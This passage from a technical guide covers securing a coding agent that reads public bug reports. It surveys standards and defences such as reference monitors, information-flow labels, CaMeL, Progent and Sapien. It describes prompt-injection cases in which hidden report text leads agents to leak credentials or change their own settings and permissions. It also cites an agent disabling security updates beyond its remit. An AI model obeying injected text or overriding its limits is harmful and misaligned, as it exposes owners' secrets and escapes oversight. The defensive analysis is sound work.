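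Hugging Face's framework smolagents is stricter by default. Its model also writes Python, but the code may load only eleven standard modules, for jobs such as arithmetic and handling dates, unless developers permit others. In *Autonomous AI Agents*, a study for the security company NCC Group, Williams (2025) examined an example from Hugging Face's course on agents, which had more than 100,000 sign-ups. The example permitted six more packages, including pandas and numpy, two of the most common tools for data analysis, which can both read and write files. In Williams's tests, the model's code used the permitted packages to read source files from the disk and to create a new one, although not every time. An attacker who managed this could overwrite the agent's own code.

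The published test script specifies two small models that are now out of date, but a better model wouldn't remove the weakness, because it comes from what the packages can do. Developers who permit pandas are probably thinking about tables, just as the people who permitted ping were thinking about network tests. Williams recommends keeping the default list, writing a narrow tool for each outside service and running the code in a container in production.

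### What filters can and cannot do

Filtering the text before the model reads it is difficult because a good bug report is full of instructions that the agent should follow, such as "Run the parser on an empty file." A filter that removed every instruction would make the report useless. A selective filter would have to decide which instructions serve the user, which is the judgement that the model already gets wrong. Even a model that ignored all instructions in a report could be misled by a false statement in it, such as a claim that a certain safety check causes the crash and should be removed.

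Attackers can also keep trying until they get past a filter. If a filter catches nine out of ten hostile reports, an attacker who posts ten different versions has a 65% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9¹⁰), assuming each version independently has a 10% chance of passing. In practice, the attacker can learn from each failure and improve the next version. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites repeated findings that persistent attackers get past both models trained to ignore injected instructions and detectors built to spot them.

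A filter that checks each step separately may also miss a leak that several steps cause together. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports on tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security, who attacked agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own repositories. In Anthropic's agent, one step approved a command because it looked safe, and a later step published the output by default. Each decision was reasonable alone, but together they leaked secrets. Anthropic patched each hole Meged reported, and he kept finding others. Novee sells security testing, so it has an interest in such findings, but Anthropic paid Meged for findings in each round.

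Filters are still worth having. The maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool, planted a crude instruction to delete code in it. Claude Code caught the instruction, but some other agents missed it. NVIDIA values filters for stopping opportunistic attacks. Filters can also do some simple jobs reliably, such as removing text that a person reading the report can't see. When a filter blocks a report, the company learns that someone is trying to attack it. The threat model should assume that a filter reduces the number of attacks but that one still gets past it.

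### From the bug report to the repository token

The company can now trace the route that worries it most, from a public report to the token that can write to all its repositories. A control could block this route at any of six points.

| Point on the route | Possible cut | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker to harness | A maintainer approves each report before the agent starts | Hostile text that the maintainer can't see or doesn't recognise |
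| Harness to model | A filter removes hidden text and blocks known attacks | New wording |
| Model to harness | The harness refuses tool calls that the task doesn't need | Anything that the agent can do by running tests |
| Harness to container | The harness keeps the token and pushes the branch itself | Bad code in the branch |
| Container to network | The container can contact only listed addresses | Secrets that the agent puts in a pull request |
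| Token to repository | The token can only propose changes to one repository | A bad change that a maintainer merges |

Requiring a maintainer's approval would resemble the default described in GitHub Next's *Security Best Practices*, which lets only people with write access to a repository start an agent. With 200 reports a day, approval would take more than three hours even at one minute per report, and the maintainer could still miss an attack. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes an attack on GitHub's Copilot agent in which the hostile text was invisible on the page, so the user who assigned the issue to the agent had no reason for suspicion. The agent then sent out four credentials through an ordinary push to the repository, which its network firewall allowed.

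The first three cuts also do nothing about a hostile package, whose code runs inside the container without the model's help. Keeping the token out of the container protects it from the report, the package, and a model that prints all its settings while debugging a failed test. Narrowing the token is the only cut in the table that still helps if an attacker takes over the harness. The company should make these two changes first and treat the other four as useful additions.

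The narrower token should restrict reading as well as writing. Levi reports in *GitLost* that a public issue could make GitHub's own agent product leak data from private repositories in the same organisation. According to InfoQ (2026), that product gives agents read-only access by default and passes anything they write through controlled outputs. These limits on writing did not prevent the leak, because the agent could read private data and had some way to send it out.

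Moving the token also adds an arrow to the diagram, because the harness now collects a finished branch from the container. The arrow goes from a place where strangers' code runs to a program that holds both secrets. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* describes a flaw of this type in a workflow that used OpenAI's Codex, where a file left by one agent could manipulate the next. The harness should treat the branch as untrusted data. It can check that the branch is going to the right repository and push it, but it shouldn't run anything in the branch or take settings from it.

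## Choose the standards to build to

The company now knows which parts of its agent worry it most, but it still needs requirements to build to, both to catch what its engineers have missed and because customers will want evidence that the agent is secure. As of late October 2026, no single published document covers an agent that runs code, so the company has to combine a European standard, guidance from six national agencies and a general American catalogue of security controls. It then has to check whether two EU laws apply to it.

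### What conformance proves

A standard is a set of numbered requirements, agreed by a recognised body, that an assessor can check. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) comes from ETSI, one of the bodies that write official European standards. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a company can ignore every "should" and still conform.

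Passing an assessment shows that the company met the requirements at the time. A company can meet some requirements just by producing a document or an analysis, so a weak threat analysis that missed the attack route through its image converter could still pass. An independent assessor's finding is stronger evidence than the company's own declaration.

A control catalogue lists controls for organisations to choose from. NIST's SP 800-53 has more than a thousand controls and additions to controls, and each organisation selects the ones that suit its systems. Conformance means that the selected controls are in place, so a customer needs to see which controls were selected as well as the result. An overlay makes much of the selection in advance. NIST's overlay for industrial control systems, for example, tailors part of the catalogue and adds advice specific to those systems. Outside government,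 overlays are voluntary, and NIST invites organisations to use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them.

Official guidance is advice from a public body. Nobody certifies a system against it, so a company's claim to follow it is self-reported. Guidance can still be more useful than a standard because agencies can publish it sooner and write about one kind of system in detail.

A law penalises the people it covers if they break it. Complying lets a company sell or use its product and proves that the product meets a legal minimum. EU product laws tend to state an aim and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European Commission lists in the EU's Official Journal for a particular law. If a product meets one of these standards, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Having "EN" in its name doesn't give a standard this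 effect. EN 304 223 cites the EU's AI Act only as background, mostly to explain how the standard's roles relate to the act's, so conforming to it doesn't prove that a company complies with the act.

### The European standard

ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it. It covers AI systems that somebody intends to deploy, including generative AI, and leaves out systems that academics build only for research. Its thirteen principles fall into five phases:

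- **Secure design:** train staff about AI threats, design for security as well as performance, evaluate threats and manage risks, and keep humans responsible.
- **Secure development:** track and protect assets, secure the infrastructure, secure the supply chain, document data, models and prompts, and test.
- **Secure deployment:** tell users how the system handles their data and how to use it safely.
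- **Secure maintenance:** supply updates and patches, and monitor the system's behaviour.
- **Secure end of life:** dispose of data and models properly.

Most duties fall on developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and on system operators, who deploy and maintain one. A third group, data custodians, controls permissions on data. One organisation can hold several roles. In the example, the model's vendor is a developer. The company is a system operator and probably also a developer, because it connected the model to a harness and tools. It can't assume the vendor has handled every duty in the developers' column.

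| Subject | Developers | System operators |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that developers can't fix | Tell system operators | Tell end-users |
| Testing | Test before release | Test before deployment, with the developers' support |
| Updates | Provide patches where possible, and plan for cases where they can't | Deliver the patches to end-users |
| Records | Keep an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts | Log system and user actions |
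| Incidents | Write and test incident and recovery plans | Do the same, and adapt disaster recovery to attacks on AI |

The duty to tell the next party about unfixed threats suits agents well. If no developer can remove prompt injection from a model, the vendor has to tell the company so, and the company has to tell the maintainers who work with the agent's pull requests.

Four parts of the standard apply most directly to running code. Provision 5.1.2-6, a version of least privilege, limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs to function and requires a risk assessment of those permissions. The company's repository token doesn't meet this requirement, because fixing bugs in one library doesn't require access to every repository. However, the provision mentions only permissions on other systems, not what a command may do on the machine where it runs.

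Clause 5.1.3 requires developers and system operators to analyse threats, and to repeat the analysis whenever a new setting or configuration option brings new risks. If the company let its agent read attachments for the first time, it would have to revisit its threat model. Developers also have to manage the risk of functions the system doesn't need, such as image input when the task uses only text. System operators then apply controls to the risks they have found, taking into account cost and how much risk they are willing to accept.

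Clause 5.2.2, on infrastructure, calls for suitable access controls on APIs, models, data and processing pipelines, a published policy for people who want to report vulnerabilities, and tested plans for incidents and recovery. Clause 5.2.3 requires secure supply-chain processes. A system operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured component has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls to reduce it. For the bug-fixing agent, that means giving a written reason for keeping an image converter that nobody maintains, and replacing the converter may be easier.

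No provision of the ETSI standard requires isolating the code that an AI system runs. The closest is 5.2.2-3, under which developers create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, kept separate by technical controls. Its stated purpose is to keep non-public training data inside those environments. A company could comply and still let its agent run commands on a server that holds customer records. The standard mentions prompt injection once, in the introduction. Its threat-modelling provision lists only data poisoning (planting bad training data) and two ways of working out what data a model was trained on.

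A strict assessor could argue that the general provisions require isolation. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires a design that withstands adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, and a competent threat analysis of an agent would surely identify hostile commands as a threat. But the clause on controls lets the operator weigh the cost of isolation against its own tolerance for risk, so two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same unisolated agent. A company that wants isolation, or a customer that wants it from a supplier, should write it as a separate requirement.

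### The six agencies' guidance

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published in May 2026 is specifically about agents. It sorts their risks into five categories:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker steals its identity. The over-trusted procurement agent belongs here.
- **Design and configuration:** a flaw in the set-up, such as a permission that the system checks only at start-up, gives an attacker a way through.
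- **Behaviour:** an agent does something that its developers did not intend. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might turn off security updates because they need a reboot.
- **Structure:** a fault spreads among connected agents and tools. One agent's invented output becomes another's input, and repeated hand-offs use up the system's resources.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which agent or design choice caused an error, because each agent made a small part of the decision and the logs are in pieces.

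The categories overlap. In the agencies' example of a behaviour risk, an insider asks an update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, which it can do because it has permission to write anywhere in the file system. This is just as much a privilege risk, and narrower permissions would solve it. The categories work better as a checklist than as a way of assigning each risk to a single category.

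The agencies organise their advice by stage of a system's life. At the design stage, they want each agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys, so that other systems can tell which agent is making a request. They also want an up-to-date register of authorised agents, and other systems should refuse any agent that isn't on it. Developers should place security controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, including at tool calls, and avoid relying on any single control.

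For the development stage, the agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions, and a rule that agents can't change their own privileges. That rule would have stopped the attack on Amp, in which the agent edited its own list of permitted commands. Testers should try an agent in a sandbox before production and vary its autonomy, tools and access, because an agent that behaves well with a search tool may behave differently once it can run code.

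For deployment, the agencies advise starting with low-risk tasks and little access, and extending both as evidence accumulates. An agent should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. While it runs, the operator should log its tool calls and decisions, issue credentials for one privileged action at a time, and check every request at a central policy decision point (much like a reference monitor). People should approve actions where mistakes have serious consequences, such as system resets, deletion of critical records and network egress. Designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval. The company would need that flexibility because its agent contacts the package registry on every run and nobody could approve each connection.

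The agencies go further than ETSI on isolation. They advise operators to isolate agents "where possible", put high-risk agents in separate domains and prevent them from writing to logs. In an appendix of prerequisites, they add that organisations should build the system's infrastructure in a secure, sandboxed environment. This advice doesn't specify what a sandbox for the agent's commands has to keep out, or whether an ordinary container is strong enough. The phrase "where possible" also makes it easy for a team to skip isolation when it is inconvenient.

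Other parts of the advice deserve some caution. The agencies want agents to consider how far they can trust a data source when making decisions. This may reduce mistakes, but it relies on the model's judgement, which prompt injection corrupts. Their guardrails also include deny lists, the kind of filter that failed in SGLang and Semantic Kernel. And they recommend more than a hundred practices without ranking them, so a small team could spend months on trust scores for agents before limiting a token's permissions.

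The document's plainest advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Bug fixing arguably qualifies if the agent's token only lets it propose changes to the library's repository, but it doesn't qualify with the company's present token.

### What NIST has finished

NIST has four projects that a security team is likely to come across, but only one has produced final guidelines. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, or SP 800-218A for short, has been final since 26 July 2024, according to NIST. It adds AI-specific advice to version 1.1 of the Secure Software Development Framework, NIST's general practices for writing secure software. A team has to use the two together. A team that cites the framework should give the version, because NIST's *There’s Still Time to Comment! Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version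 1.2* invited comments on the first public draft of a successor until 30 January 2026.

Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) describe their profile, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, as a starting point rather than a checklist. It covers building models and incorporating them into other software, but not deploying or operating the result, so it omits much of what the company needs. Each task has a priority and notes that distinguish recommendations from considerations, which are only points for an organisation to think about.

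Task PO.5.1, which has high priority, is to separate and protect every environment used in software development. Its note lists, as a consideration, separating execution environments from each other as far as feasible. The task applies to the bug-fixing agent more directly than anything in EN 304 223 does, because the agent builds and tests software in its container.

Another recommendation, under task PW.5.1, fits agents less well. Booth and colleagues advise developers to encode a model's inputs and outputs so that no unauthorised code can run. This is good advice for a chatbot, whose output is only meant to be read. An agent's output includes commands that the harness is supposed to run, so its developers first have to decide which commands are authorised. The profile also treats code written by AI and code written by people alike, on the assumption that somebody will check all of it for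 vulnerabilities before use. The maintainers should therefore make sure that the agent's pull requests are checked for vulnerabilities before they merge them.

The second project is an AI profile of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which describes the results a security programme should achieve under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first of these directly concerns the company's agent. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists three working sessions in April and May 2026 and still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". The draft can help a manager organise a security programme, but a company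 can't sensibly claim conformance with it while NIST is still revising it.

The third is AI 800-5, which summarises replies to CAISI's questions about agents. Riggs and colleagues report, for example, that respondents wanted the government to provide implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. Readers could mistake the document for guidelines because of its official-looking number, and a supplier that claims to comply with it has made that mistake.

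The fourth, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, would help the company most. It is the page of a project to write overlays for five uses of AI, two of which are a single agent and a group of agents working together. Until 20 October 2026 the project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). It is now called COSIS, following an executive order of 29 September 2026 that requires US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Earlier documents keep their old titles, so finding all the project's documents requires searching for both names.

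After the renaming, the page listed both agent overlays but did not include their text. The only overlay material to download was an annotated outline for predictive AI, which covers systems that forecast or classify rather than act. That outline, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), describes five planned volumes, the last of which covers single and multiple agents. NIST intended to publish drafts of the first two by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (April to June) and finish the series in 2027. The page showed neither draft in October, so the agent volume may well be late too.

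The company doesn't have to wait for it, because SP 800-53 already contains controls that suit an agent. AC-25 calls for a reference monitor that resists tampering, checks every request and is small enough to analyse. SC-39 requires a separate execution domain for each process. SC-7(5) blocks network traffic by default and permits it by exception. CM-7(7) covers code from sources that offer little or no warranty, a description that fits packages from a public registry well. Such code may run only with explicit approval and in a confined physical or virtual machine.

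The catalogue includes no statement that an agent needs these controls. NIST publishes standard selections of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact, and all three leave out AC-25 and CM-7(7). Even a company that applies the strictest selection has to add both itself. An agent overlay should save it that work.

International standards are no further along. In 2025, ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, reached the draft stage, at which national bodies vote and comment on the text. A company should check ISO's catalogue for a final edition before citing the standard in a contract. The document offers guidance rather than requirements, so an assessor could not certify against it alone.

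### What EU law requires

The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers hardware and software products on the EU market that connect to a device or a network. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers and apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, with secure default settings and a limited attack surface. They must also list each product's main software components and supply security updates.

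Manufacturers already have to report severe incidents and any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, a duty that began on 11 September 2026. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem, and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

The bug-fixing agent isn't a product under the act, because the company only uses it internally. The company is the library's manufacturer if it supplies the library as part of its business. If it only supports a free library that others build into commercial products, it may be an "open-source software steward", a role with lighter duties. An incident can count as severe if it could put malicious code into a product, so a manufacturer whose repository token was stolen would probably have to report it. The company then needs logs that quickly show what the thief did with the token.

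Article 15 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk AI systems, which include systems for sorting job applicants. It would cover the recruitment system in David C's example of prompt injection but not the bug-fixing agent. The article requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and resistance to outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It lists data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs that make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. Hostile instructions in a CV fit the description of inputs that make a model err, although the article doesn't use the term prompt injection. It doesn't mention sandboxes either.

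The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery. Where the Cyber Resilience Act also covers a high-risk system, meeting that act's essential requirements generally satisfies the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15.

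### From engineering step to clause

For the bug-fixing agent, EN 304 223 is a reasonable base because its requirements are checkable and cover the whole life of the system. The company can add controls from SP 800-53 where the standard has no requirement, and use the agencies' guidance to decide how to apply both to an agent. The table follows the order of the work. Entries in the guidance column are headings from the agencies' guidance. "Consider" marks the weakest kind of note in SP 800-218A.

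| Engineering step | EN 304 223 | Agencies' guidance | SP 800-218A | SP 800-53 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the components | 5.2.1-1 | Manage third-party components | PS.3.2 | CM-8 | Optional settings that turn a flaw on or off |
| Trace the threats | 5.1.3-1 | Threat modelling | PW.1.1 | RA-3 | EN 304 223 doesn't list prompt injection among the threats to model |
| Limit and check actions | 5.1.2-6 | Privileges and authentication | PW.1.1 (consider) | AC-6, AC-25 | EN 304 223 doesn't require a check outside the model |
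| Isolate the code that the system runs | None; nearest is 5.2.2-3 | Isolation; Appendix A | PO.5.1 (consider) | SC-39, CM-7(7) | No AI document here makes it a firm requirement or says how strong it has to be |
| Restrict network access and credentials | 5.2.2-1, in general terms | Human in the loop; Appendix A | PO.5.1, on exposed secrets | SC-7(5), IA-5 | EN 304 223 doesn't mention egress |
| Check models, packages and extensions | 5.2.3-1, 5.2.3-2 | Manage third-party components | PW.4.4 | SR-3, SI-7 | Little on packages that an agent chooses during a task |
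| Test the whole system | 5.2.5-1, 5.2.5-2 | Red teaming; Appropriate evaluation | PW.8.1, PW.8.2 | CA-8 | No pass mark for resistance to attack |
| Deploy in stages | None | Progressive deployment | Out of scope | CM-3, on changes in general | Only the guidance asks for stages |
| Patch, log and respond | 5.4.1-1, 5.4.2-1, 5.2.2-5 | Monitoring and auditing; Threat modelling | RV.1.1, RV.2.2 | SI-2, AU-2, IR-4 | EN 304 223 sets no deadline for a patch |

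## Decide what the system may do, and enforce it outside the model

EN 304 223 calls for limits on an AI system's permissions but doesn't require a check outside the model, so the company has to add that check itself. It first has to decide what the agent needs to do, because it doesn't have to guard permissions it never grants.

### Does the task need code execution?

A model can do a lot of useful work on bug reports without executing code. It can sort reports, spot duplicates and suggest a cause, all by producing text for a maintainer to read. To fix a bug, however, an agent has to run the tests to find out whether its change worked. Designers can choose from roughly four levels of authority for the system.

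| Level | What the model's output can do | Use in the example | What an attacker who controls the model can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No execution | Inform a person | Summarise a report and suggest a fix | Mislead the reader |
| Fixed tools | Call functions that developers wrote, with arguments that the model chooses | Read a file, open a pull request | Misuse any of the functions, in any order |
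| Restricted language | Run small programs built from permitted operations | Make the same edit in many files | Combine permitted operations in ways nobody planned |
| Full shell | Run any program in the execution environment | Install packages, use any debugging tool | Anything that the environment and its credentials allow |

The first level applies only while a person reads the output. If another program reads the text and runs any command it finds there, the model has shell access.

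Teams can also easily put a tool at the wrong level. An agent that edits the code under test can make `run_tests` do whatever a shell could do, even though the function looks like a fixed tool. Similarly, the restricted Python in smolagents became much less restricted once developers permitted pandas. A team should rate each tool by the most that its arguments and input files can make it do.

The bug-fixing agent gets a full shell inside the container, because it can't do the job without one or something equivalent. It can affect the repository and everything else outside the container only through a few fixed tools in the harness.

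Tighter limits may hurt an agent's performance less than engineers fear. *Permission Denied* (2026) measured coding agents under increasingly strict security policies and found that performance didn't fall uniformly. In most of the extra failures, the agent either used up its budget or finished with a wrong solution. Wrong solutions are the more awkward kind of failure for the company because they look like good ones. The company should test the agent on old bugs with known fixes while the limits are on.

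### The argument against deploying such agents

AI Now argues that such limits are not enough for important systems. It claims that current models can't distinguish safe instructions from untrusted data because of their architecture, so changes to the model can't fix the problem. Reducing an agent's autonomy gives attackers fewer openings but doesn't remove this weakness. Human oversight isn't enough either, because people under time pressure tend to trust the machine and tire of its prompts. AI Now concludes that organisations should keep agents out of cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure.

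Its advice on ordinary uses is nearly as strict. It recommends against any agent that reads untrusted data if one of these also holds:

- the agent can run arbitrary code;
- it has access to security-critical environments, including its own host and configuration files;
- its output feeds an automated process that doesn't sanitise its input, or informs decisions about security or safety.

The bug-fixing agent meets the first condition on every run, so the company would have to give it up.

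Defenders of limited deployment can accept all of AI Now's claims about models and still disagree with its conclusion. If an agent works in a disposable container and can only propose changes to one repository, the worst result of a successful injection is a bad proposal, and the company can decide whether to accept that risk. The six agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks rests on similar reasoning.

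So the dispute is mostly about whether something outside the model can limit the harm. AI Now writes that the mitigations engineers commonly deploy will fail against its attack, but its experiment tested only the agents' own judgement and approval classifiers and didn't try to break out of a sandbox. The experiment is therefore good evidence about models but weak evidence about outside controls. AI Now's argument is much stronger when the permitted action is itself dangerous. An agent that runs a water plant has to open valves, and no list of permissions can distinguish opening the right valve at the right time from opening the wrong one.

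The case for the company's agent therefore depends on narrowing its token first. Even then, a popular library makes a bad merge expensive.

### A guard on every tool call

A reference monitor for an agent sits between the model's tool calls and the tools. The company could give it a policy like this one, which the harness fills in with the report's number before the agent reads the report:

```
Task: report 4127
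allow   read_report         id = 4127
allow   run_in_container    any command
allow   push_branch         repo = library, branch = agent/4127
allow   open_pull_request   repo = library, from = agent/4127
ask     add_package         any name, exact version
refuse  everything else
```

Suppose a line hidden in the report causes the model to try to push its branch to the billing repository. The harness receives a call to `push_branch` with `repo = billing`. The monitor checks the arguments against the rule for that function and refuses the call because the repository doesn't match, without having to determine whether the report was hostile. It then returns an error to the model, which can carry on with the real task.

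This works only if the agent can't edit the policy, as the attack on Amp showed. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports tests by Forever Security in which a planted instruction file led OpenAI's Codex to change its own settings and install a malicious package in more than 90% of attempts. The changed settings applied to every later session on the computer. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists blocking writes to configuration files, wherever they are, among its mandatory controls. The policy and the monitor therefore belong outside the container, with the harness's other settings.

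The policy permits any command inside the container because judging shell commands by their text is unreliable. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) counts 171 public advisories about bypassing command approval in coding agents, and shows that a checker can interpret a command differently from the shell that runs it. Li proposes interpreting the command once and executing exactly the version that the checker approved.

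Another approach is to monitor what commands do. *Tether* (2026) traces system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, and infers the agent's actions from them. It caught every violation in two benchmarks of coding agents, with a false alarm rate of 2.3% to 5.0%. These results cover only runs whose actions it could model. If that rate held for the company's runs, false alarms would stop between 5 and 10 of its 200 daily reports. The company may prefer to control what leaves the container instead of monitoring commands.

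### Following the data

A permitted call can still expose confidential data. The policy above lets the agent open pull requests, which anyone can read on a public project. If the agent has seen an unpublished security fix for another product, the policy would let it paste that fix into the pull request's description.

Information-flow control deals with this by tracking where data came from and restricting where it can go. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, use two marks, "untrusted" and "secret", so a piece of data can carry neither, either or both. Tracking then takes three steps:

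1. **Label the sources.** The bug report is untrusted, the unpublished fix is secret, and the company's own template for pull requests carries no mark.
2. **Combine the labels.** A result gets every mark that any of its inputs had. The template with the report's title pasted in is untrusted. Add a line from the unpublished fix and it is untrusted and secret.
3. **Check at the exits.** A public pull request can't take secret data. The argument that chooses a repository can't take untrusted data.

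The second step has to cover decisions based on secret data as well as copies of it. A program that sends an email whenever an account balance passes some threshold reveals something about the balance, even if the email doesn't state it. The tracker therefore has to treat anything the program does because of a secret as secret.

This bookkeeping fails when data passes through a language model. The prompt combines the template, the report and the fix, and nobody can tell which of them influenced a given word of the output. The only safe assumption is that all of them did, so every output must be treated as untrusted and secret, and a strict monitor would refuse every pull request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. It suggests research directions, such as removing one input at a time to see whether the model's action changes, but none is a working solution yet.

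### How CaMeL keeps labels useful

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) avoids the explosion by keeping untrusted data away from the model that plans. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) explains the design CaMeL builds on with the example of a user who wants a summary of some meeting notes sent to a particular employee.

A privileged model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short Python program that finds the notes, summarises them and sends the summary to the employee. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. When the notes arrive, the interpreter stores them in a labelled variable that the privileged model never reads. To summarise them, the program calls a second, quarantined model that has no tools, and the interpreter passes the notes' label on to the summary. Before sending anything, the interpreter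 runs a policy, a small Python function that checks from the labels whether this recipient may have this data.

An instruction hidden in the notes can spoil the summary but can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before the notes were opened. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injection can only change the value of a variable, and the labels exist to control what happens to such values.

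Garby and colleagues have since rerun CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the emails, files and bank records an agent reads while doing office tasks. They tested it with two different models. With CaMeL's policies on, no attack succeeded in the 588 attacked runs that finished. With the policies off, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622. Most of the protection on these tasks therefore came from separating CaMeL's two models, since about two-thirds of the attacks needed a tool call that the program would never contain.

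CaMeL completed 37.5% of the unattacked tasks with the policies, compared with about 67% to 71% without them. The exact figures are uncertain because the sample was only 16 tasks, each run three times, but the drop was large for both models.

Weak models also struggle with CaMeL because they often can't write a program that runs. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested it on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Attacks succeeded in 20 of 13,935 attempts, but one model failed to write a program that ran in 68% of its runs. On average, CaMeL completed 24.9% of unattacked tasks, compared with 59.4% for an agent with no defence. It also used 94,000 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a similar increase with GPT-4o, at 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens for the median task. Increases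 of this size would roughly triple the company's bill for the model.

CaMeL's label tracking also has gaps. It raises a variable's label only in the branch that runs, so a program can sometimes reveal a secret through a step it skipped. When a program fails, CaMeL tries again in a loop that the tracking doesn't cover. Garby and colleagues built their own interpreter with machine-checked proofs that rule out such leaks. It matched CaMeL's results without policies, within the margin of error, and let through 2 attacks in 1,296 runs.

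Both of those attacks hit the same task, in which the user asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had changed the file. No labelling scheme can solve that, because the user had delegated the decision to untrusted text. The system could only follow the file or refuse all such requests.

A system of several agents can be attacked even when each agent is protected individually. If one CaMeL agent passes a summary to another as part of the second agent's instructions, the second agent's privileged model treats any untrusted text in the summary as though the user had written it. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated an attack that works this way, and they propose sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually, and 0.0%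 with separate channels.

CaMeL doesn't fit bug fixing well, because a planner that can't look at the code can't choose which line to change. The company can still borrow its structure. The harness is the privileged part, and its fixed plan names the report, the repository and the branch before the agent reads anything. The whole coding agent is the quarantined part, and the harness labels everything that leaves the container as untrusted. If no secrets go into the container, label explosion does little harm, because only one label is left to track.

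### Who writes the policy?

The company can write its policy by hand because its agent has one job. A general assistant might summarise an inbox and later send a refund, and no fixed list of permissions suits both. Several systems therefore have a model write a new policy for each task.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules much like those in the example, which name tools, set conditions on their arguments and refuse calls by default. A model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether each change would permit anything new. Progent applies the change automatically unless it would, in which case somebody has to approve it.

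In one example, a user asks the agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, so the model that writes the policy proposes permission to read mail and post to Slack, which needs approval. Once the agent has learned the user's Slack name, the model limits posting to that name, which needs no approval because it narrows the agent's permissions. Then a hostile message asks the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model proposes allowing this, the change would widen the agent's permissions, so it goes to the approver.

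On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Xu and colleagues got worse results when their 15 open-weight models wrote the policies. Attacks succeeded in 4.9% of attempts, compared with 16.7% for an undefended agent, and the policies blocked at least a quarter of the changes that agents tried to make while under attack. Larger models in the same family did no better, and across the Qwen3 models the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest to 14.2% for the largest. This happened because the larger models followed injected instructions more readily and their policies didn't make up for it.

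*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system in which a model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent starts, without seeing untrusted text. The policy describes permitted sequences of calls, so whether it allows a call can depend on earlier calls and their results. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", it requires the agent to list the transactions first, and then allows a payment only to a sender and for an amount that appear in the list. A stranger can't change this rule but can still put misleading data in the list.

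In tests of Sapien, an attack counted as ruled out only if the policy left no way to carry it out, even for an attacker with full control of the agent. Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62% to 85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, while the agent completed nearly as many tasks as an unrestricted one. On Toolathlon, Sapien ruled out about twice as many attacks as a plain list of permitted tools did, but at least 15% remained possible.

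Sapien handles requests such as "complete the items on my to-do list" by leaving a gap in the policy and filling it in after the agent has fetched the list. "Fix the bug in report 4127" has the same form, but a stranger wrote the report, so the stranger's text would help determine the policy. This is a good reason for the company to keep its handwritten policy.

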